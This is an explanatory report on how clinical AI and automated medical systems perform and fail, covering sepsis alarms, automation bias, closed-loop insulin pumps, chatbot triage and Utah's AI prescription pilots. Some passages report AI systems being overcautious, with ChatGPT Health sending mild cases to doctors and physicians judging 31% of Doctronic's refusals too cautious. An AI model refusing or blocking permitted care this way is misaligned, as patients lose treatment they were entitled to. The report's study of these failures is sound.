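The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copies another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expects. The model also gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases, not 60%.

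The validation may also be circular. It counts a case as sepsis only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study was not designed to test whether fewer patients died.

The alarm's measured performance also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it both ways on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Counting each patient once, by their highest score, gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then took the recent score at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis followed within eight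 hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to a nurse's experience, because a nurse has to judge each alert when it appears, without knowing whether the score will go higher.

These hospitals had not retrained the model, which probably explains some of the poor result. Dutta and colleagues, whose hospitals had retrained it, found an AUC of 0.84 for predictions over eight hours. When they set the threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases, but only about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

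Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first, to reduce their number. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then blocks the later, correct alert. A hospital that mutes alerts needs some other way to notice that a patient is getting worse, such as a nurse's regular checks.

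### TREWS and the question of who benefits

The best-known evidence that a sepsis alarm can help comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Clinicians can confirm or dismiss its alerts. The developers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the others. The difference was 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) after adjustment for how ill the patients were, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review.

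Patients who really had sepsis were more likely to survive when clinicians responded quickly to the alert, but this doesn't show that the quick response caused the difference, because clinicians weren't randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly. A patient with textbook symptoms may get a quick confirmation and also be easier to treat. A well-staffed ward may confirm alerts sooner and also give better care in every other respect. The developers could adjust only for what was in the records. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so a hospital can't use the result to estimate how many lives it would save by installing TREWS.

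A randomised trial would answer that question better. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, includes one from Thailand that randomised groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but this result does not show that they did, and the trial took place at a single centre.

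Bayesian Health sells a commercial version of TREWS, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in April 2026. In the supporting study of 7,732 hospital visits, doctors identified 233 cases of sepsis, and the device flagged 185 of them (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset. The lower end of the confidence interval was 74.2%, which missed the company's preset target of more than 80%. The FDA accepted the device on its overall performance, including the accuracy of individual flags, of which 11.7% were true. The share of true alerts was about the same in Michigan in 2021, but the device caught more than twice as large a share of the cases, in a population where sepsis was half as common.

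The predicate was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which scores a patient once, after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. The new device scores all adult patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The FDA decided that this difference raised no new safety questions, though monitoring all adult patients will produce more false alarms than scoring only suspected cases.

### When the person checking agrees with the machine

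Alarm fatigue leads clinicians to ignore correct alerts, but they also tend to accept wrong ones, which is called automation bias. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI, and the researchers had made 12 of these suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

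When an AI misses a problem, the people checking it can become more likely to miss it too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked readers' eye movements. When the AI wrongly marked a mammogram with cancer as clear, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Their reading was no longer an independent check, because the AI's result had changed where they looked. A sepsis model that fails to raise an alarm could have a similar effect on a busy ward, although this study didn't test that.

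Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. All could consult a chatbot's advice on six written cases, but for a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and the patients were fictional, but the random assignment makes other explanations for the gap unlikely.

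Clinicians can also lose the skill they need to check an AI's output. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight polyps in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

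This result is worrying, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison of 1,443 patients. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and a heavier workload could have made the doctors less thorough. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight and paid less attention without it, a habit that might be reversible. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a longer period and then test all of them without it.

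### A trial in which AI helped

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported by Gommers and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The women were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, and usually two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. In interim results, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

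Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference could have been due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced the number of cancers that screening misses. It does show that a programme can use far fewer readings without missing noticeably more cancers.

The Swedish result is consistent with the experiments on automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues made the AI wrong in 12 of 50 cases to see what people do when it fails. The Swedish trial measured the combined effect of the AI's right and wrong answers at the rates at which they occur in practice. Radiologists can find more cancers overall with an AI and still do worse than they would alone on the mammograms it misjudges. The trial is the better guide for a hospital deciding whether to use such a system. The experiments matter more to anyone who relies on the radiologist to catch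 the AI's errors, particularly if an update or a new scanner makes those errors more common.

The way the Swedish programme divided the work may also have helped. It kept two readers for the mammograms where a mistake was most likely to matter, and it didn't repeatedly interrupt people who had other work to do. The trial didn't test the radiologists afterwards without AI, so it can't show whether their skills declined.

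### Which decision-support software the FDA regulates

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out mammography AI and TruDi's labelling of CT scans. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, and it must support a health professional's decisions. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains.

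A sepsis alarm that reads health records could arguably meet all four. But the FDA's stricter 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or supported an urgent decision, partly because clinicians in a hurry are more prone to automation bias. Covington notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought some of these limits had no basis in the law.

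The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 with a new version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the changes as incremental. One change lets developers offer a single recommendation without device review when only one option makes clinical sense, provided the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the revisions more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA issued them without asking for public comment. They quote the FDA's commissioner, who said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

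Sepsis alarms are still regulated, and the FDA cleared the commercial version of TREWS as a device almost four months later. But its predicate, ImmunoScore, came through the De Novo route in an application from 2023, when Epic's first model had already been running in hospitals for about five years.

The fourth condition assumes that clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed written cases of respiratory failure. Without AI advice, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on, accuracy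 was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the small improvement could have been due to chance.

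## Glucose sensors and automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin pump can change its user's dose every few minutes, day and night, without anyone approving the change. The user can step in, but may well be asleep. By contrast, a nurse who gets a sepsis alert examines the patient before anyone starts treatment.

Insulin is the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures and loss of consciousness. Too little insulin causes glucose to build up in the blood while the body burns fat instead and releases acids called ketones. This can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, which is fatal without treatment.

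### From reading to dose

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor on the arm or abdomen that measures glucose in the fluid around the cells. Its readings can lag behind a finger-prick blood test by up to 15 minutes, according to WTOP News' *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). The Dexcom G7, a common sensor, gives a reading every five minutes, and Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 2 Plus gives one every minute, according to Sutter Health (2025).

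In a closed-loop system, software uses a sensor's glucose readings to control the insulin pump. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning users still have to enter their meals. Slides from ABCD (2025), a British association of diabetes specialists, set out the rules of Control-IQ, the algorithm in pumps made by Tandem Diabetes Care. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the prediction is below 3.9 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), the pump stops delivering insulin, and if it is between 3.9 and about 6.3, the pump delivers less than usual. From there up to 8.9 the pump keeps to the user's preset rate, and above 8.9 it delivers more. Above 10, it can also give a correction dose of 60% of the calculated amount.

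### What automation achieves

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 112 people to the closed loop and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. The main outcome, the share of time that glucose stayed between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L, rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day.

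The same kind of sensor that controlled the pump also measured that outcome, so sensor errors could have made the results look better than they were. But results from a laboratory blood test that reflects average glucose over several weeks also improved more in the closed-loop group. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, and one person, in the closed-loop group, had ketoacidosis. With 168 participants, the trial was too small to compare harms this rare.

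A follow-up trial by Brown, Beck and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 109 of the closed-loop users either to keep the system or to switch to a simpler one that only suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose. Over the next 13 weeks, those who kept the system spent about 68% of the time with their glucose in the target range, compared with 60% for those who switched.

In a larger study, Karges and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 14,000 people aged 2 to 20 with type 1 diabetes, mostly in Germany. Closed-loop users spent more time in range than people whose pumps did not adjust automatically, and had severe hypoglycaemia about as often. But they had 1.7 cases of ketoacidosis per 100 patient-years, compared with 1.0 for the others. As with TREWS, patients were not randomly assigned, so the closed loop may not explain the difference. If it did contribute, one reason may be that people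 who rarely have to intervene take longer to notice that their insulin has stopped.

Closed-loop dosing is still beneficial enough that, in the Australian Diabetes Society's *Strengthening Safety through Regulatory Standardisation for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* (2026), five professional bodies call it the standard of care for type 1 diabetes.

### Sensors that read too low

On 24 November 2025 Abbott began recalling certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because some gave readings below the true glucose level. The fault was a manufacturing defect rather than an AI failure, and Abbott (2025) traced it to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and the company estimated that half had already expired or been used.

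By then Abbott had received 736 reports of severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them from the United States, and seven reports of deaths, none from the United States. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 reported serious injuries and still seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. These reports describe harm associated with the sensors and have the same limits as the TruDi reports. Dividing 860 by 3 million would not give an injury rate either, because 3 million is the number of sensors in the United States and most of the reports came from other countries.

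The company would not tell The Canadian Press (2025) which countries the injuries and deaths occurred in. A family in Oakland, California, has also linked a relative's death to the device, according to Patient Safety Learning, a patient-safety charity. Nobody has publicly established that the sensor caused the death.

The FDA attributes the danger to wrong treatment decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping or delaying insulin. People make these decisions themselves, based on the glucose reading they see. Neither the FDA nor Abbott attributes any of the reported injuries or deaths to an automated pump.

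The best evidence that pumps were involved comes from New Zealand. In 2026 the primary-care organisation Pinnacle Health told its practices about a national response to severe harm from the sensors, including intensive-care admissions for ketoacidosis. Its *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue* warns that false lows can reduce insulin delivery for people using a Ypso pump with CamAPS, another dosing algorithm. It does not state that the patients in intensive care used one. A sensor comparison by KidsHealth (2025), a New Zealand information service, shows that the Libre 3 Plus could display its readings there only through a Tandem pump or the CamAPS app. Most of its users therefore probably had pumps, and some of the injured patients probably did too, but the public record does not confirm this.

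### How a false low travels through the loop

The following example uses invented figures and a simplified version of Control-IQ's rules. A woman goes to bed at 23:00 with a true glucose level of 9.0 mmol/L. Her sensor always reads 6.0 mmol/L too low, so it shows 3.0, and the pump stops delivering insulin. Insulin she received earlier keeps her glucose steady for two hours. After that, her glucose rises by 1.0 mmol/L an hour with no insulin, rises by 0.5 an hour at half her usual insulin rate, and stays level at the full rate.

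| Time | True glucose (mmol/L) | Sensor reading (mmol/L) | Insulin from this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | 9.0 | 3.0 | None |
| 01:00 | 9.0 | 3.0 | None |
| 01:24 | 9.4 | 3.4 | Half the usual rate |
| 04:00 | 10.7 | 4.7 | Half the usual rate |
| 06:36 | 12.0 | 6.0 | Usual rate |

At 01:24 the predicted reading reaches 3.9 and the pump restarts at half rate. It returns to the full rate at 06:36, when the predicted reading reaches 6.25. Over the night she misses the equivalent of five hours of background insulin. With an accurate sensor, the same rules would have given her slightly more insulin than usual, because 9.0 is above the 8.9 threshold.

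Unlike the slimed chlorine probe, this sensor still responds when glucose rises, so the error does not grow without limit. The loop settles once the reading is normal, with her true glucose 6.0 higher. If the sensor read 10.0 too low, her glucose would settle near 16. Real insulin takes time to work, so her glucose would probably overshoot these levels before the restarted dose took effect.

A reading of 3.0 would normally also set off a low-glucose alarm. If she trusts the reading and drinks juice, her true level might rise to 11.5. The sensor would then show 5.5, as it might after she treated a real low, so the new reading would seem to confirm that she did the right thing.

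If she pricks her finger at 23:00 instead, the blood test shows 9.0, so she knows the sensor is wrong. She turns off automatic dosing, the pump continues at her preset rate, and she wakes up with a level of about 9 rather than 12. The test works because it does not depend on the sensor. The endocrinologist interviewed by WTOP News advises patients to do a blood test whenever a sensor shows a low. Abbott more narrowly advises one when readings do not match symptoms or expectations, but someone who is asleep can't notice a mismatch.

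The pump's fallback would not have helped her. CamAPS reverts to the preset rate when it cannot work properly, according to a notice about incompatible phones from the distributor Pharmaco. That is a sensible safe state, but a system enters it only if it detects a fault, and 3.0 is a plausible reading.

### When the dosing system stops

Faults elsewhere in the system can also cut off insulin. In February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app, which displays data from the t:slim X2 pump and lets users control some of the pump's functions. The app could crash and the phone's operating system would relaunch it, sometimes repeatedly. These cycles added Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

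In March Tandem started a recall covering 85,863 devices in the United States. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 224 reported injuries and no deaths as of 15 April. The first update did not completely fix the problem. In August Tandem warned that batteries might still be running down, and it released another version 11 days later. The fault was in an app that most users would have thought of as a display, so the algorithm could have been calculating every dose correctly throughout.

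A more recent recall, of certain Tandem Mobi pumps, involves many more reported injuries. These pumps can falsely detect a blockage in the insulin flow, then sound an alarm and suspend delivery until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026, according to Newsroom America (2026). Stopping the pump does little further harm if a tube really is blocked, because the insulin isn't getting through anyway, but after a false alarm it causes the insulin shortage that the alarm is supposed to warn about.

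A pump can also appear to be working when insulin isn't reaching the body, because its algorithm tracks the insulin ordered and has no measure of how much arrives. In 2026 Insulet recalled batches of its Omnipod pumps because a tear in the tube that enters the skin could let insulin leak out. *Pods OMNIPOD (pompe à insuline externe)*, from the French medicines reference Vidal, cites 24 serious reports worldwide. In automated mode the pump may warn the user that it has restricted delivery, but Insulet cautioned that the leak can also occur without an alert.

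### Three parts, cleared separately

The FDA allows the sensor, pump and dosing software in an automated insulin system to come from different companies. Between 2018 and 2019 it created separate categories for sensors, pumps and dosing software that can work with other makers' products. The first device in each category went through the De Novo route, and later ones can use the 510(k) route if they meet that category's requirements. The American College of Physicians (2024) describes the dosing software, an "interoperable automated glycemic controller", as a program that adjusts insulin by connecting to a compatible pump and sensor.

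Interoperability lets patients choose a combination of devices that suits them, and a company can improve a sensor without repeating the trials of every pump. But one faulty component can then affect several products. An Abbott brochure lists automated systems from four makers that work with the company's Libre 3 Plus sensor. A production fault in that sensor is therefore a potential common-cause failure for all of these systems, even if their algorithms differ.

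Accuracy standards for sensors reduce this risk but cannot remove it. The Australian Diabetes Society and its partners propose limits based partly on the FDA's. When true glucose is between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L, more than 99% of readings would have to be within 40% of it. The sensor in the example, which showed 3.0 at a true level of 9.0, was 67% too low, far outside that limit. But companies would do the proposed test, which involves at least 100 people and three production lots, before the sensor goes on sale, so it can't detect a production fault that arises two years later. Abbott's own tests confirmed the Libre 3 problem only after users reported false lows.

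Connections between devices create other hazards. The FDA requires makers of interoperable pumps to show that treatment stays safe when communication with a connected controller drops out and returns. Tandem still had to recall software in February 2025 over a fault that followed a lost sensor connection. When readings resumed after a gap, the software estimated how glucose had changed in between. It got the trend wrong if the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 milligrams per decilitre (about 14 mmol/L), and the pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists only 85 units. Tandem phoned each customer with instructions to turn off automatic dosing.

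A second recall that August was much larger, at 122,958 units, though the FDA put it in a less serious class. Pumps with certain software versions could give an unexpected correction dose when paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor, according to RegDataLab (2025), which republishes FDA records. Tests of the pump or the sensor alone could easily miss such a fault, so each combination needs its own tests, repeated whenever either company changes its product.

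Warnings can also fail to reach patients when more than one company is involved. When New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, announced the Libre recall, it told clinicians they did not need to contact patients, who would have received a message in their app. Medsafe's *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025) mentions the risk that people might skip insulin, but not that a pump might withhold it. Some users never received or understood the notices, and suppliers had probably sent out some faulty sensors after the recall began. Pinnacle Health reported that health workers ended up contacting about 1,800 users directly.

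Chris James, who manages Medsafe, told a conference in June 2026 that he did not know how many people dismiss such alerts without reading them, or don't use the app at all. *Connected devices lead Medsafe to rethink safety alerts* (McBeth, 2026) reports that Medsafe has three people to oversee every medical device on sale in the country and relies heavily on manufacturers and importers to report problems quickly.

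## Medical advice and triage by language models

A chatbot built on a large language model will answer almost any medical question based on whatever the user types, and usually no clinician sees the answer before the user acts on it. An insulin pump's algorithm, by contrast, works from a few numbers and can only change the dose of one drug. In Utah, companies are testing AI systems that decide whether a patient gets a prescription.

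### How a chatbot's advice can injure someone

If someone with a dangerous illness asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital and it answers that they can wait, the illness may get worse in the meantime. Harm from this kind of false reassurance is hard to identify afterwards, because the patient might have waited anyway.

A user can also act on a wrong dose from a chatbot. A parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 22 pounds, and type only "22". If the chatbot treats the number as kilograms, the usual 15 mg per kilogram comes to 330 mg instead of 150 mg. Several such doses a day for days can damage the liver.

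A language model can also give unsafe advice when the user leaves out an important fact. A woman who asks what to take for a sore knee may not mention her blood thinner because she does not know it is relevant. Ibuprofen is a reasonable answer to her question, but taken with a blood thinner it could make her bleed. A pharmacist would probably have asked what else she takes.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid, began hallucinating and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not confirm what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked an older version a similar question, it suggested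 bromide as a substitute and gave no specific health warning.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. Makers of medical devices must report injuries to the FDA, but companies don't sell general chatbots as medical devices, so most of these injuries would never enter the agency's database. Most of the other evidence comes from tests that didn't involve sick people.

### Capable models, unassisted users

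Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do. They gave 1,298 participants written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to name the likely conditions and choose a course of action. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

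On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of the scenarios and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

So most of the models' medical knowledge never reached the people who needed it. Some was lost because users left out symptoms, and some because they misapplied correct advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) also note both problems when they discuss such studies in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. But developers have most often used medical examinations to show progress, and a model that scores higher on them won't necessarily ask better questions.

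### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, partly to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on GPT-5-mini in "thinking" mode. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms only and one with findings such as blood results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. In each of its 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to recommend one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

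The system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios. The system made no such errors in a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Responses | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
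| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Pooling all six emergencies would give an error rate of 17%. The rate of wrong advice in real emergencies depends on how many resemble the asthma attack and how many resemble the stroke, so neither 52% nor 17% estimates it. The asthma patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one response, the system identified his slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but then discounted it. The danger came from how his condition was likely to progress, which may be harder for a model to assess than a classic set of symptoms.

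The system was also too cautious with mild illness. In 83 of 128 responses to complaints that patients could safely monitor at home, it sent them to a doctor, though never to an emergency department. Making it more cautious overall would therefore involve the same trade-off as lowering the threshold of a sepsis alarm.

ChatGPT Health can also show a banner linking to a suicide crisis line, but it did so inconsistently. The researchers described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when they gave only his symptoms and in none of 16 when they added normal test results, even though normal blood tests don't make a suicidal patient any safer.

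The test could exaggerate the danger, because its four-level format didn't allow a warning to go to hospital at once if breathing got worse, which an ordinary answer might have included. It could also understate the danger, because real users rarely describe their symptoms as clearly as a doctor writing a scenario.

A later study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, compares three newer models on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk scenarios, the advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. These rates of 8% to 22% are well below 52%, but the two studies used different scenarios, and the later one tested general chatbots, not ChatGPT Health. The samples are also small, so 4 errors in 50 is consistent with a true rate of about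 2% to 19%. Neither study covers the models released in autumn 2026.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

The results look better when the user is a clinician and the model gives feedback without being prompted. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the AI Consult tool at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As they fill in a patient's record, GPT-4o reviews each step and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must open and acknowledge a red alert but can then keep their original decision.

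Penda gave a randomly chosen half of its clinicians access to AI Consult, and the study compared almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14 visits.

These figures also imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most errors remained. Reviewers also found a diagnostic error in 21% of the visits where the tool's final signal for the diagnosis was green. Two doctors who reviewed the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the absolute rates are uncertain. This disagreement affects the comparison less, because the same panel judged both groups blind.

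Nobody has shown that patients recovered better with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients have no follow-up data. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, so an independent repeat would be useful.

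The tool had little effect on treatment in its first month. Many clinicians were ignoring the red alerts, and heavy use had slowed the system so much that advice could arrive after a clinician had told the patient what would happen next. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, coached its staff and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20%.

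Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place, down from 45% of visits to 35%. They seem to have learned from it, unlike the Polish endoscopists, who found fewer growths when they worked without their AI. But Penda did not test whether the improvement would last without the tool.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a limited use of AI for medical decisions, although CISA advises against letting language models make safety decisions for industrial equipment. In January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 12 months. State and federal law technically forbid this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

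The AI can renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Its list of about 190 drugs also leaves out injections and short courses of antibiotics. When the AI detects clinical uncertainty, it passes the request to a physician.

Human review in Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah is due to decrease over three phases. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, the contract requires physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision after the fact. The last phase has only a monthly review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published seven months into the pilot, when it was still in its first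 phase, describes a lighter second phase in which the company checks 10% of cases.

In early results reported by Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would hold back about 65 of them, and about 20 would get neither physician's approval. In the last phase, the pharmacy would fill those 20 prescriptions before any physician saw them. Most would probably do no harm, but the figures come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

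Physicians thought 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. This would save patients trouble but would probably also let through more renewals that a physician would have stopped.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of the AI's safety because a licensed clinician had authorised every renewal. It would be weak even without that check, because if all of the first 250 patients avoided serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 80.

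The AI's main limitation is missing information. It relies on pharmacy dispensing records and what the patient tells it. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what such records can omit, including failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. The office concedes that these gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats, but it decided not to require access to full medical records. It points out that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills without those records, and by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. People who can't renew a prescription may stop taking a drug they need, so refusing renewals is not always safer.

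The office's case is weaker on the choice of drugs. It relies partly on the pilot excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum proposes requiring laboratory tests to renew several drugs on the list, including two blood thinners and a diuretic. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and asking patients about bleeding and new painkillers before each renewal of a blood thinner.

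The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called for its immediate suspension on the grounds that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was reviewing every decision, but that answers the objection only for the first phase. The American College of Physicians argued that high agreement with physicians doesn't establish that the tool is safe without their sign-off. Even a few disagreements can be serious if they involve the patients most at risk.

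Utah kept the pilot, dropped two drugs from the list and has since let AI write first prescriptions. In October 2026 Nolla Health began offering them for eight acne treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% a month. The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so the state can learn how such a system fails with much less risk to patients than if it prescribed heart drugs.

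### Who should answer for the errors

Each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Utah's policy office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with Doctronic already makes the company responsible for monitoring the system and leaves injured patients free to sue the company.

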